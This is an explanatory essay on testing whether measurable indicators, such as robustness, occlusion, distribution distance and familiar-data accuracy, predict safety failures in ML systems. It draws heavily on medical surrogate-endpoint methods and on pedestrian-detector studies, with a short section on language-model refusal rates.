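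In this example, the noise test represents a check on a reference image of each scene, and a miss is a failure during the encounter itself. Update A meets Prentice's requirement because, once we know the result of the noise test, we learn nothing more about the risk of a miss from knowing which version produced it. Update B does not meet the requirement: the risk of a miss still differs sevenfold between encounters that pass the noise test and those that fail it, but the update has not reduced the number of missed people.

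The last of the four checks is hard to use in practice because a small study can easily miss a remaining effect. The guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* calls the criteria conceptually important but of limited practical use. Most later work instead measures the strength of association at two levels, described in *Statistical validation of surrogate outcome measures* (Buyse, 2011). Individual-level association means that patients who do better on the surrogate do better on the final outcome. Trial-level association means that treatments with larger effects on the surrogate have larger effects on the final outcome.

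An indicator can predict outcomes for individual patients even when a treatment's effect on the indicator barely predicts its effect on the outcome. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) discusses breast cancer patients who receive drugs before surgery. Those with no cancer left by the time of surgery had less than half the rate of later relapse and similar events (a hazard ratio of 0.44). But across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, a drug's effect on the chance of having no cancer left at surgery explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on those later events. Disease-free survival was a much better surrogate for overall survival in another group of breast cancer patients, with a trial-level figure of 85% (interval 67% to 100%).

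For a detector, individual-level association is the association between the indicator and failures across inputs. Trial-level association is the extent to which updates that improve the indicator more also reduce failures more, so each data point is a pair of versions. This differs from comparing unrelated detectors, which may have different training data, cameras and developers. A developer needs trial-level evidence when deciding whether to release an update.

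Buyse and colleagues give three reasons why a strong individual-level link may not carry over to trials, and each has a counterpart here. First, a treatment can affect survival in ways the surrogate doesn't capture, just as retraining on noisy images can make a detector worse at recognising children. Second, some patients are healthier to begin with and do well on both the surrogate and survival, just as people in bright daylight are easy to detect with or without noise. Third, doctors may treat patients more aggressively after a poor result on the surrogate. Similarly, a car may be designed to slow down whenever its detector has low confidence, so an update that raises the detector's confidence also makes the car slow down less often.

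### The CAST trial

People who have many extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these beats, so doctors had good reason to hope that they would also prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) took patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress and randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on these two drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (NEJM Journal Watch, 1991). *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues, 2026) puts the risk of death from arrhythmia at 3.6 times that of the placebo group, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 7.9.

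Extra heartbeats were linked to death, and the drugs suppressed them as intended. But the drugs also slowed electrical conduction through the heart, which may set off more dangerous rhythms in recently damaged tissue.

A similar failure could occur in a pedestrian detector. Suppose its bounding boxes often flicker on and off between images before it misses a pedestrian. A developer could remove the flicker by requiring a person to appear in several consecutive images before the detector reports them. The flicker score would improve, but the car would react later to people stepping off the kerb.

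Karakasis and colleagues point out that most patients in CAST had suffered a heart attack within the previous 30 days, and argue that doctors have applied the result too broadly. The trial does not show that the drugs are dangerous for everyone. Evidence against an indicator comes from a particular operating domain, just as evidence for it does.

When an indicator improves, failing to detect an improvement in the outcome is weak evidence against the indicator. In simulations of cancer screening trials, *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* found 76% power to detect an effect on a valid surrogate and 37% power to detect an effect on deaths. Many trials will therefore detect a benefit on the surrogate but not on deaths, even when the surrogate is sound. Similarly, if an update improves a detector's robustness but the team sees no clear drop in misses, the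 team may have counted too few misses to detect one.

### How large an improvement is enough?

A developer cannot work out from a trial-level correlation alone how much an indicator has to improve. Medical statisticians use the surrogate threshold effect for this, which is the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a statistically significant effect on the final outcome. The threshold is higher when the association is weaker or the measurements are noisier.

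Schultzberg calculates a version of it for an illustrative customer-support system, where changes in a test score explain 60% of the variation in how updates affect real customers. An update has to raise the score by 2.94 percentage points to bring the risk that it doesn't help down to 10%. About 14% of updates reach this threshold, another 6% look bad enough to reject, and the remaining 80% need a live experiment. If the test is twice as noisy, the threshold rises to 5.18 points.

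Schultzberg also tried the method on 183 real changes to news headlines, using a language model's ratings of how informative each headline was. The ratings explained about 2% of the variation in the effect on clicks, although both measurements were fairly reliable. The threshold was 134 points on a 100-point scale, so no change could qualify on its rating alone. Informativeness may be a poor guide to clicks, and neither example concerns safety. A safety argument would also need a stricter threshold, tied to the acceptance criterion, because an update can reduce failures and still leave too many.

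Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care judges a surrogate by the confidence interval of its trial-level correlation. According to *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment*, the institute treats a surrogate as highly reliable if the lower limit is at least 0.85 and as invalid if the upper limit is at most 0.70. By these thresholds, an indicator with a correlation of 0.5 across 13 model changes (confidence interval −0.07 to 0.82) would be neither highly reliable nor invalid. With 13 changes, the observed correlation would have to reach about 0.95 for the indicator to count as highly reliable.

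Even a strong link between an indicator and an outcome can weaken over time. Buyse and colleagues report that across ten early trials in advanced colorectal cancer, the treatment effect on tumour progression explained 98% of the variation in the effect on survival. In a later analysis of 22 trials, the figure was 46%. They suggest that better treatments after progression can weaken such a link. Similarly, a detector's robustness might become less informative about a car's safety failures once the car has a better radar.

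### Changing one property at a time

In data from ordinary driving, a correlation between rain and missed pedestrians could have several explanations, because rain is more common in some cities, at some times of year and perhaps in drives using some software versions. *Survival and Surrogate Biomarkers in Interventional Oncology Trials* requires randomised trials for the same reason, because a patient's initial health can influence the treatment, the surrogate and the outcome.

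Engineers can run the same scene twice and change only one property. Burton suggests changing inputs to vary the properties that could trigger errors. For example, a simulator can add rain to a street scene while keeping the pedestrian, the parked cars and the light the same. Any difference in the detector's output is then an effect of the simulated rain.

Pairing also reduces the amount of data needed. Suppose a detector misses the person in 120 of 10,000 dry scenes and in 180 of the same scenes with rain. If it misses the person both times in 100 scenes, then it misses 20 people only when dry and 80 only in the rain. The comparison depends on these 100 scenes where the results differ. If rain had no effect, we would expect a split near 50 to 50, with a standard deviation of 5, so the result is six standard deviations away. With two unrelated sets of 10,000 scenes and the same miss rates,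 the difference would be only about 3.5 standard errors from zero.

The experiment measures how simulated rain affects this detector. Real rain also brings spray, reflections and people hunched under hoods, so the team should compare the simulated effect with recordings from wet streets. The team should also use observational data to estimate how often it rains where the car will drive, because the simulator doesn't measure that.

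Changing only one property of a *model* is harder. A developer can train ten detectors with noisy images and ten without, using the same architecture and different random starting points. But training on noisy images may alter calibration and accuracy along with robustness, so a lower miss rate does not show that robustness was responsible. All 20 detectors also test the same change, so in medical terms they amount to one trial. A trial-level link requires many different changes, each with its own effect on robustness and on misses.

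### Oversampling failures

When failures are rare, labelling a random sample wastes most of the effort on successes. The team can instead sample more heavily where it expects failures, provided it records each input's probability of being sampled and weights the input by the inverse of that probability.

Say a fleet has logged a million encounters with pedestrians, 20,000 of them on rainy nights. The team labels 10,000 encounters from rainy nights and 10,000 from all other conditions, and finds 500 misses in the first group and 10 in the second. The raw miss rate is 2.55%, but each labeled rainy-night encounter represents two in the log, and each of the other labeled encounters represents 98. The weighted total is 500 × 2 + 10 × 98 = 1,980 misses in a million, or about 0.2%.

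Half of that estimate depends on ten misses, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.14% to 0.26%. Because the team oversampled rainy nights, it has very little data about other conditions. Weighting also cannot account for situations that had no chance of being selected. For example, if the team searches only the encounters that a monitor flagged, it cannot learn how many failures the monitor overlooked.

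Researchers sometimes choose cases by outcome, for example by collecting 500 misses and 500 successful detections. Half of that sample is failures by design, so they cannot estimate the failure rate from it unless they know the sampling probabilities. They can still estimate how much rain multiplies the odds of a miss. However, an ordinary correlation coefficient changes with the mix of failures and successes, so a coefficient from such a sample does not describe normal use.

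### Fixing the prediction in advance

A team that tests 20 candidate indicators on 13 models could easily find a correlation with safety failures by chance. With 13 models, a correlation above about 0.55 or below about -0.55 passes the usual 5% significance test. If all 20 indicators were unrelated to failures and to one another, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed.

Researchers should write down the indicator, the definition of a failure, the group of models and the expected result before looking at the outcomes, and then test the prediction on new models. The group needs to be fixed in advance because a researcher who chooses it afterwards can create a correlation or make one disappear. For example, Schultzberg constructs two classes of software changes in which the test score has no correlation with the real effect. Pooling the classes gives a squared correlation of 0.81,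 because one class has higher averages on both.

A numerical prediction is a harder test than a prediction of direction alone. Almost any downward slope would fit the prediction that more robust detectors will miss fewer people. A prediction that an update will lower the miss rate from 1% to between 0.6% and 0.8% fails if the new rate is outside that range, and it is closer to what an assurance case needs. Developers can make a blinded forecast of this kind by simulating a deployment and recording the expected failure rates before release.

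### Incident reports and field data

Incident databases can reveal kinds of failure that nobody had thought to test for, and engineers can recreate the reported cases in simulation. The AI Incident Database, for example, collects public reports of harm, many of them from the news. But such reports seldom include the indicator's value for the system involved, and they leave out the uses in which no harm occurred. If one chatbot appears in 40 reports and another in ten, the first may be more dangerous, or it may have more users and attract more journalists.

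Outsiders can calculate a failure rate from Waymo's published miles and crashes, but to test an indicator they would also need each software version's mileage and its robustness or calibration results.

For language models, shared conversations can at least show what people ask. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, multiply the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of benchmark requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content. The second category is more than a hundred times as common in the conversations. By the paper's formula, the model would answer a self-harm request about once in 90,000 queries and a sexual one about once in 110. (The paper prints a lower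 rate for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its formula.)

This corrects for the operational profile, but it still assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as benchmark requests in the same category. It also counts every answer as equally harmful. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 79% rely mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail rates, and only 36 distinguish degrees of severity. To find out whether refusal scores track harm, researchers would need conversations from many models, independent labels for the harmful answers, and each model's benchmark score from before its release.

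Developers already hold much of this data, but their release decisions can make it misleading. Schultzberg points out that when a company releases updates based on a test score, without a live experiment, it doesn't learn what the experiment would have shown. The link between test scores and live results could then weaken, and the remaining experiments might not reveal it. Schultzberg proposes running the full experiment on a random sample of those updates.

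## Which properties of inputs go with failure?

A pedestrian detector misses more people in some scenes than in others. Engineers can look for dangerous scenes by naming conditions, such as fog, distance or a parked van that hides someone's legs. They can also calculate how much an input differs from the training data. Named conditions are easy to explain in an assurance case, but someone has to think of them first. The calculation could, in principle, flag a scene that nobody listed.

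### Weather and light

Herd and colleagues, whose CUBICS method estimates reliability separately for each situation, applied it to YOLOv12-Large, a recent object detector. They trained the detector on BDD100K, a set of 100,000 driving images labelled with weather and time of day, and counted how many people it found in the 10,000 validation images:

| Conditions | People | Detected | Share detected | 95% interval |
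|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65.3% | 65–66% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65.0% | 64–66% |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 58.1% | 53–63% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 22.7% | 8–45% |

The overall figure is almost exactly right for clear days and far too high for fog at dawn or dusk. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this, since even the upper end of the fog interval is well below 65%. But the intervals are calculated as if each person were an independent trial, and the 22 people may come from only a few images. Five kinds of weather and three times of day also give 15 combinations, and the most extreme result among many small groups is usually partly luck. The fog result is a good reason to collect more foggy images, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of the miss rate in fog.

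When CUBICS weights the situations by how often they occur in these images, the overall rate stays at 65.3%. If the car instead drove somewhere with frequent fog, where fog at dawn or dusk accounted for 5% of its encounters with people rather than 0.09%, the overall rate would fall to about 63%. Because the rate in such fog could be anywhere from 8% to 45%, the overall rate could be from about 62% to 64%, and more clear-day images would not narrow that range.

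The starting assumption affects estimates for small groups most. CUBICS starts with the equivalent of two imaginary observations, one detection and one miss, so its estimate for the fog group is (5 + 1)/(22 + 2), or 25%. With a more pessimistic or optimistic start, this estimate ranges from 21.7% to 28.3%, while the clear-day estimate changes by only 0.04 percentage points. The validation images contain a single truck on a foggy night, which the detector missed. CUBICS estimates a 33% detection rate for such trucks, with very high uncertainty. This estimate is more sensible than 0%, but it comes mostly from the starting assumption.

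Wrong condition labels are a more serious problem. Herd and colleagues simulated them by moving up to half of the clear-day results into other groups. The estimate for snowy nights, which had plenty of data, changed moderately, while the one for foggy dawns rose visibly after even a small transfer. By a rough calculation, moving 1% of the clear-day people, or 42 of them, would add about 27 detections and 15 misses to the fog group, raising its detection rate from 23% to 50%. Herd and colleagues conclude that mislabelling mainly blurs the differences between situations and doesn't create false confidence. But by their own formula, the uncertainty for the fog group would fall from 0.083 to 0.030 here, so the estimate would be too high and its uncertainty too low.

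Finer categories would reveal more, because failures may cluster in a narrower condition, such as people in dark clothing at night. But ten properties with three values each give 59,049 combinations, more than twice the number of people in the validation images.

A label such as "foggy" is vague. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) replace such labels with ranges that sensors can check while a car parks itself. They divide fog into five levels by visibility, from more than 1,610 metres to less than 60, and rain into three levels by centimetres per hour. Experts first estimate the probabilities that connect these conditions to safe detection, and data can later correct those estimates.

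They also used decision trees to learn the limits of safe operation from simulated drives. One pair of learned rules looks backwards if the fog value means visibility, as it does in their list of conditions. In heavy rain at more than 57 kilometres an hour, the rules count driving as safe when visibility is below about 2.6 kilometres and unsafe when it is higher. Perhaps few simulated drives covered these conditions. An engineer should check such a rule on new drives before relying on it.

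### Size, distance and occlusion

Small pedestrians in an image are often also blurred and low in contrast, so a correlation between detection failure and one of these properties could be due to another. *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016) examined size, blur and contrast separately. A detector's scores for real people overlapped heavily with its scores for false alarms at small sizes, but the overlap hardly changed with blur or contrast. The paper concludes that small size is the main cause of poor detection and that the blur and contrast measures are uninformative.

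Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, measured how a pedestrian's size in the image affected detection by 44 detectors, 11 training runs for each of four architectures. They calculated that a car travelling at 30 kilometres an hour on a slippery road needs about 22 metres to stop. A person at that distance is about 190 pixels tall in their images, so they counted clearly visible people of at least that height as near and the rest as far. Averaged over several confidence thresholds, the four architectures missed 3.8% to 5.2% of the near pedestrians and 9.0% to 12.4% of the far ones. Each architecture's miss rate was 2.2 to 2.8 times as high for far pedestrians as for near ones.

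Distance is therefore a good indicator of errors, but not necessarily of safety failures, because a car has more time to correct an error about someone far away. The boundary also depends on speed. By the same formula, a car at 50 kilometres an hour needs about 45 metres to stop, and a person at that distance would be about 93 pixels tall. Many of the pedestrians that Feifel and colleagues treat as less critical would matter at that speed.

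The usual benchmarks for detecting partly hidden (occluded) pedestrians are hard to compare. "Heavy" occlusion means 35% to 75% hidden in one and more than 80% in another, and annotators often have to guess where the hidden feet are. In *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability*, Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues (2022) built a test set of 820 pedestrians with occlusion from 0% to 99%, calculated from the visible body parts, and ran seven detectors on it. Detections generally began to drop markedly once more than half of the person was hidden.

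Performance dropped at different levels of occlusion for different detectors. RetinaNet began to decline at about 30% occlusion, while two "single-shot" detectors still found most people at 60%. But those two also produced roughly 100 times as many false alarms as some of the others. In one example image, one of them drew 84 boxes, and only one was correct. A detector that proposes boxes almost everywhere will find more partly hidden people, so miss rates need to be compared at the same number of false alarms.

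Miss rates also vary with which part of a pedestrian's body is hidden. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), the miss rate was on average 21.1 percentage points higher when a lower-body joint was hidden than when it was visible, compared with 12.2 points for the upper body and 4.7 for the head. Parked cars hide the lower body, which these detectors seem to need most. The share of the body hidden would not distinguish people behind parked cars from people whose upper body is behind a sign.

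Small size and occlusion are the best-supported input indicators of missed detections. Studies with different detectors and images have found more misses for small objects and for occluded ones. But the numbers vary between detectors. For example, the threshold for occlusion can be 30% for one detector and 60% for another. A team can use the general pattern to decide what to test, but it has to measure the rates on its own detector.

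### Difficulty for people

Fog, blur and occlusion have no common unit, which makes it hard to say whether a detector copes better with one than with another. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, use human performance as the unit. They took existing data in which people sorted images into 16 categories under 65 combinations of distortion type and strength. For each combination they calculated

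$$\Delta=\frac{\bar l_{d}-\bar l_{u}}{s_{u}}$$

where $\bar l_d$ and $\bar l_u$ are people's average accuracies on the distorted and undistorted images, after a transformation to log-odds, and $s_u$ is the standard deviation for the undistorted images. If people are 95% accurate on clear images and 80% on blurred ones, for example, the log-odds fall from 2.94 to 1.39. With a standard deviation of 0.5, Δ is about −3.1.

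The models' accuracy broadly fell as the images became harder for people. The models were usually more accurate than people on clear images but often less accurate on strongly blurred ones. Assessors who base an acceptance criterion on a careful human driver should pay particular attention to conditions where people still cope and the model doesn't. The study had only four participants in each condition and used a task much simpler than driving, so it can suggest such conditions but can't settle how dangerous they are on the road.

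### SafeML

Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues, in *SafeML*, propose a monitor that needs neither a list of conditions nor the correct answers. It works on batches of inputs:

1. During training, the developers store how the values of each input feature are distributed within each class.
2. In use, the system collects a batch of new inputs and groups them by the class that the model predicts.
3. The monitor calculates a statistical distance between the new and the stored distributions.
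4. It converts the distance into an estimate of accuracy. If the distance is small, the system carries on. If it is large, the system hands over to a person or a fallback.

One of the distances is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance:

$$D=\max_x\,\lvert F_{\text{train}}(x)-F_{\text{use}}(x)\rvert$$

F(x) is the share of inputs with a value of at most *x*. For example, 20% of the training images and 55% of the new images might be at or below a certain brightness. If no other brightness level gives a larger gap, D is 0.35. Other versions add up the differences over the whole range or give more weight to the extremes.

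The accuracy estimates varied in quality. On an artificial two-class problem, four classifiers were right about 99% of the time, and the estimate based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance was slightly too low, at 93%. A fifth classifier was right only 59% of the time, little better than guessing, but the same method estimated 77%, and an estimate based on another distance was 99%. Overestimating accuracy is the more dangerous error, and here it happened with the least accurate classifier. The distance that gave the best estimates also differed between datasets.

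Aslansefat and colleagues also report a correlation, but it links distance to the type of network traffic, not to errors. They numbered the classes of traffic (normal and several kinds of attack) and correlated those numbers with the distances. The correlation shows that different kinds of traffic have different distributions. Numbering the attacks in another order would change the coefficient, and the coefficient would be just as high for a classifier that got every record wrong.

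Later work extends SafeML to images and to the inner layers of neural networks, and a German specification on uncertainty in machine learning cites the method. SafeML still needs a threshold, and *Keep your Distance* (2022) points out that the original method doesn't say how to choose one. That paper uses power analysis to work out how many inputs a batch needs. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) describes an extension that calculates p-values for the distances by resampling. *Q-SafeML* (2025) still lists threshold tuning as a challenge.

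A p-value alone can't set the alarm threshold. When the training set is very large, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about 1.36/√n, where *n* is the size of the new batch. That cutoff is 0.136 for 100 images and 0.014 for 10,000. A distance of 0.05 between brightness distributions would therefore trigger an alarm only for the larger batch, even though the detector's failure rate is the same in both. To set a useful threshold, a team has to measure failure rates at several distances, which requires labels.

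### Surprise adequacy

*Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2018) looks at how the model responds to inputs, whereas SafeML looks at the inputs themselves. When a neural network processes an image, each neuron produces a number, and the list of these numbers is the image's activation trace. An image is surprising if its trace is unlike those of the training images. Kim, Feldt and Yoo measure this in two ways.

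The distance-based version, for classifiers, finds the closest training image that the model puts in the same class as the new one. It then finds the training image from any other class that is closest to that first training image. The score is the ratio of the two distances:

$$DSA(x)=\frac{\text{distance from } x \text{ to the nearest image of its own class}}{\text{distance from that image to the nearest image of another class}}$$

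If the distances are 3 and 4, the score is 0.75. A high score means the new image is far from its own class compared with the gap between classes. The likelihood-based score is the negative logarithm of the estimated density of training traces around the new trace, so images in sparse regions score higher.

Kim, Feldt and Yoo found that accuracy fell as they included more surprising images, both for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and for small photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10). Surprise was therefore linked to errors, though they show the link as curves and give no coefficient. The digit classifier was 99.3% accurate, so its curve depends on only about 69 errors.

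Most of the other evidence is about a different question, whether surprise can distinguish normal images from deliberately altered ones. The usual measure is the chance that a random altered image has a higher surprise score than a random normal one, where 50% is guessing. For one kind of attack on the digit classifier, the likelihood version reached 99.6% with traces from one layer of the network and 38% with traces from another. Because 38% is worse than guessing, flagging low scores would have worked better than flagging high ones for that layer.

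In *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021) repeated the test on 100 digit classifiers that differed only in the randomness of their training. The distance version averaged 97% for deliberately altered digits and 84% for digits with more realistic damage, such as changed contrast. The likelihood version averaged 92% and 78%, and its result for the deliberately altered digits ranged from 88% to 96% across training runs. A team that retrains its model therefore has to check the indicator again.

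These scores did not depend on whether the model classified an image correctly. Flagging a damaged digit counted as a success even if the model still read it correctly, and flagging an ordinary digit counted as a false alarm even if the model misread it. Weiss and colleagues reviewed how researchers had used surprise adequacy, and also found papers that used it as an approximation for missing correct answers and evaluated other techniques by how well they correlated with it. Such a correlation can show that two indicators agree, but not that either tracks failures.

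### Fifty radar classifiers

In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) tested the link with errors directly. They trained 50 copies of a network from different random starting points to recognise ten kinds of object in simulated radar images with heavy added noise. They compared each test image with the training images in the network's last hidden layer. They counted an image as an outlier if its nearest neighbour there was further away than those of 99% of the reference images.

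They looked closely at four of the networks, A to D. The table gives the share of images that each one classified wrongly:

| Network | Simulated, no noise: not outliers | Simulated, no noise: outliers | Real radar: not outliers | Real radar: outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.1% | 1.8% | 23.7% | 47.8% |
| B | 16.8% | 8.3% | 15.3% | 31.4% |
| C | 0.1% | 1.7% | 17.2% | 27.7% |
| D | 3.9% | 6.8% | 8.3% | 22.2% |

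On real radar images, all four networks made 1.6 to 2.7 times as many errors on outliers, so a monitor that flagged outliers would have some value. On the simulated images without noise, being an outlier was a much weaker sign of error, and network B was less likely to make errors on outliers than on other images.

Comparing the datasets by the share of images flagged would be even more misleading. The method flagged 48% to 92% of the noise-free simulated images, on which the networks were 91% to 99% accurate. It flagged only 16% to 32% of the real images, on which they were 69% to 87% accurate. The simulated images looked unfamiliar because they were cleaner than the training images, which also made them easy for the networks.

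Across all 50 networks, Rainey and colleagues correlated accuracy with the share of images that were not outliers. The correlation was significant for only one of the four radar datasets, the real images from a low angle, where the coefficient ranged from 0.30 to 0.36 depending on the number of neighbours. It was 0.26 for the noise-free simulated images, between −0.22 and −0.13 for the noisy ones, and close to zero for real images from a steeper angle.

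With 50 networks, a coefficient of 0.36 has a 95% interval from about 0.09 to 0.58, and one of 0.26 has an interval from −0.02 to 0.50. The two results are compatible, so they don't prove that the link exists in one dataset and not in the others. Even a coefficient of 0.36 would explain only 13% of the variation in accuracy. The results support Rainey and colleagues' conclusion that their outlier measure is not a good proxy for performance. Unlike size and occlusion, distance from the training data has no consistent direction of association with failure on new data. It can still show that a test set no longer resembles the inputs in use, which is a reason to doubt the measured failure rate even if the new inputs turn out to be easy.

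### Prompts

For a language model, the conditions to record include the request's topic and language, the prompt's length, and the number of turns in the conversation. Topic can matter a lot. In the results that Yu and colleagues used, Claude 3 Haiku was about seven times as likely to answer a harmful request for sexual content as one about self-harm.

Longer conversations are more likely to contain a failure even if the risk per answer stays constant. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer 0.5% of the time, however long the conversation has run. Then about 5% of conversations with ten answers will contain at least one harmful answer, compared with 18% of conversations with 40. A study that counts failed conversations will find a strong link with length, although the fortieth answer is no riskier than the first. To find out whether safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on, researchers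 need the failure rate at each turn. The same applies to agents that carry out long tasks, since every extra step is another chance to fail. People who continue for 40 turns may also be asking for different things from people who stop after two.

Paired tests, like the one with simulated rain, can separate these explanations. Researchers can translate a request, add irrelevant text to it, or spread it over several messages. For translations, they also need to check that the grader is equally reliable in each language.

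An input's distance from the training data is harder to measure here because developers rarely publish the data. A developer can instead compare incoming prompts with those in its own safety tests. If many users start writing in a language that the tests barely cover, the developer should label a sample of those conversations before relying on the old failure rate.

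## Which properties of a model go with failure?

Burton's inductive step infers a failure rate from measured properties of the model. The property developers usually know best is accuracy on test data from the same source as the training data. Across thousands of models, researchers have compared this accuracy with accuracy on shifted data, which comes from another place, time or camera. Most of these studies count errors rather than safety failures, so even if the two accuracies were strongly linked, developers would still have to argue from errors to safety failures in the assurance case.

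### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. For most of the shifts they tried, a model's accuracy on familiar data almost determined its accuracy on shifted data. After a transformation, the models fell close to a straight line:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted accuracy}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{familiar accuracy}) + b$$

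The function Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. This stretches the scale near 100%, where good models bunch together. For example, if *a* is 1 and *b* is −0.5, a model with 90% accuracy on familiar data gets about 78% on shifted data, and one with 95% gets about 87%.

The line explained 99.6% of the variation (an R² of 0.996) among 219 models tested on a newly collected version of ImageNet, a standard set of photographs. R² was 0.984 for satellite images from later years. For animal photographs from new camera locations, it was 0.88 for models first trained on ImageNet and 0.54 for the others.

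A developer needs labelled data from the new setting to fit the line, and could use that data to measure the model's accuracy there directly. The finding is more useful as evidence that improvements on familiar data tend to carry over to new settings.

Even in 2021 there were clear exceptions. In Camelyon17, models have to recognise tumours in tissue images from several hospitals. Models with 95% accuracy on images from the hospitals they were trained on scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on images from a new hospital.

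### Where the line weakens or reverses

*Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ho, Vo and colleagues, 2025) compared 3,000 versions of the vision transformer, a common type of image network, on eight shifted datasets. It used Kendall's rank correlation, the share of model pairs that two measurements put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The models' ranking by accuracy on familiar data matched their ranking on the mildest shift fairly well, but matched their rankings on the other seven poorly.

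Part of the contrast with 2021 probably comes from the choice of models. Miller and colleagues included very weak classifiers as well as strong ones. The vision transformers differed by an average of only 1.4 percentage points on familiar data, but by 3.8 points on shifted data, and by almost 12 points in one case. A line that separates weak models from strong ones may not correctly rank models that are nearly equal, which are the ones developers usually have to choose between. The 3,000 versions also inherited their weights from just three large networks, so they provide far less evidence than 3,000 independent models would.

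The correlation can also be negative. Suppose nearly everyone in the training city crosses the road at striped crossings. A pedestrian detector that relies partly on the stripes will do better in that city than one that ignores them, and worse in a city where people cross anywhere.

Teney, Lin and colleagues, in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found this pattern in the tissue images. They retrained the last layer of ten trained networks, using ten random seeds for each and between one and ten passes through the data. Among the versions of a single network, higher accuracy on the familiar hospitals usually went with lower accuracy at the new one. The reversal was no longer visible when they plotted all ten networks together and kept only the versions with ten passes. They also found reversals in four of five other datasets, and argue that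 earlier studies missed them by comparing too narrow a selection of models. However, the clearest reversals came from a training method designed to make models rely on different features. With ordinary training, the models differed little in their accuracy on familiar data.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can also make the correlation negative.

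### Reversals hidden by averaging

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for reversals inside datasets where the overall correlation is positive. In one experiment, 1,800 models learned to tell chest X-rays with a medical finding from those without one. Their accuracy on the familiar hospital systems correlated at 0.86 with their accuracy on 71,433 images from a new hospital system. The researchers then searched for a large subset of the new images on which this correlation was as low as possible, and found one of 55,000 images (77%) where it was −0.60.

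This is possible because a correlation does not measure how steep a trend is. Suppose a weaker model gets 76% of those 55,000 images right and 50% of the rest, while a stronger model gets 75% and 70%. The stronger model's overall accuracy is then about 74%, compared with 70% for the weaker one. A pedestrian detector could follow the same pattern if each new version got much better at easy daytime scenes and slightly worse at recognising people in wheelchairs.

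A search for negative correlations may find some by chance, so the researchers checked each subset on models that hadn't been used to choose it. Random subsets kept their strong positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong had a weak one, so general difficulty doesn't explain the reversal. In a set of online comments, the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower contained about half of the comments, but in a set of sketches it contained only 6%.

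Recognising the affected inputs in advance is harder. The X-ray models with better overall accuracy did worse on patients with conditions of the lung lining, but one such category was only slightly more common in the subset (68%) than in the full set (61%). Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that the positive correlation can be an artifact of averaging over varied examples. Anyone who relies on this correlation in an assurance case should therefore check it separately for the groups of people and conditions that matter for safety.

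Broken models can also make a line fit misleadingly well. In *Data Curation Matters*, Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025) used census data from several US states and Puerto Rico to predict whether people earn more than $50,000. When they first converted the data into text embeddings, which are lists of numbers produced by a language model, many of the trained models gave the same answer for everyone. The accuracy of such a model is the share of people for whom that answer is right, so all models stuck on the same answer sit at one point on the plot. This cluster can raise R² without making the accuracy of working models more predictable.

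### Estimating accuracy without labels

Developers often have data from a new setting but no labels for it. They can estimate a model's accuracy there with a confidence threshold. If a classifier is right on 92% of familiar images, the developer finds the threshold that its confidence exceeds on 92% of those images, say 0.7. If its confidence exceeds 0.7 on only 81% of the new images, its estimated accuracy on them is 81%.

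Another method compares models with each other. Two networks that differ only in the randomness of their training agree on a share of familiar test images roughly equal to their accuracy, according to *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024). *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) extends this idea to shifted data. Where models' accuracy on shifted data plotted against their accuracy on familiar data follows a line, agreement between pairs of neural networks tends to follow a line with almost the same slope and intercept. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a developer can fit the agreement line and use it to estimate a model's accuracy in the new setting from its accuracy on familiar data. If the agreement points don't form a line, the developer knows not to use the method.

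Agreement between models is less reliable when they use the same shortcut, because they can then agree on wrong answers. In *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023), agreement results matched accuracy results almost perfectly when the data contained no spurious correlation, such as the one between pedestrians and striped crossings.

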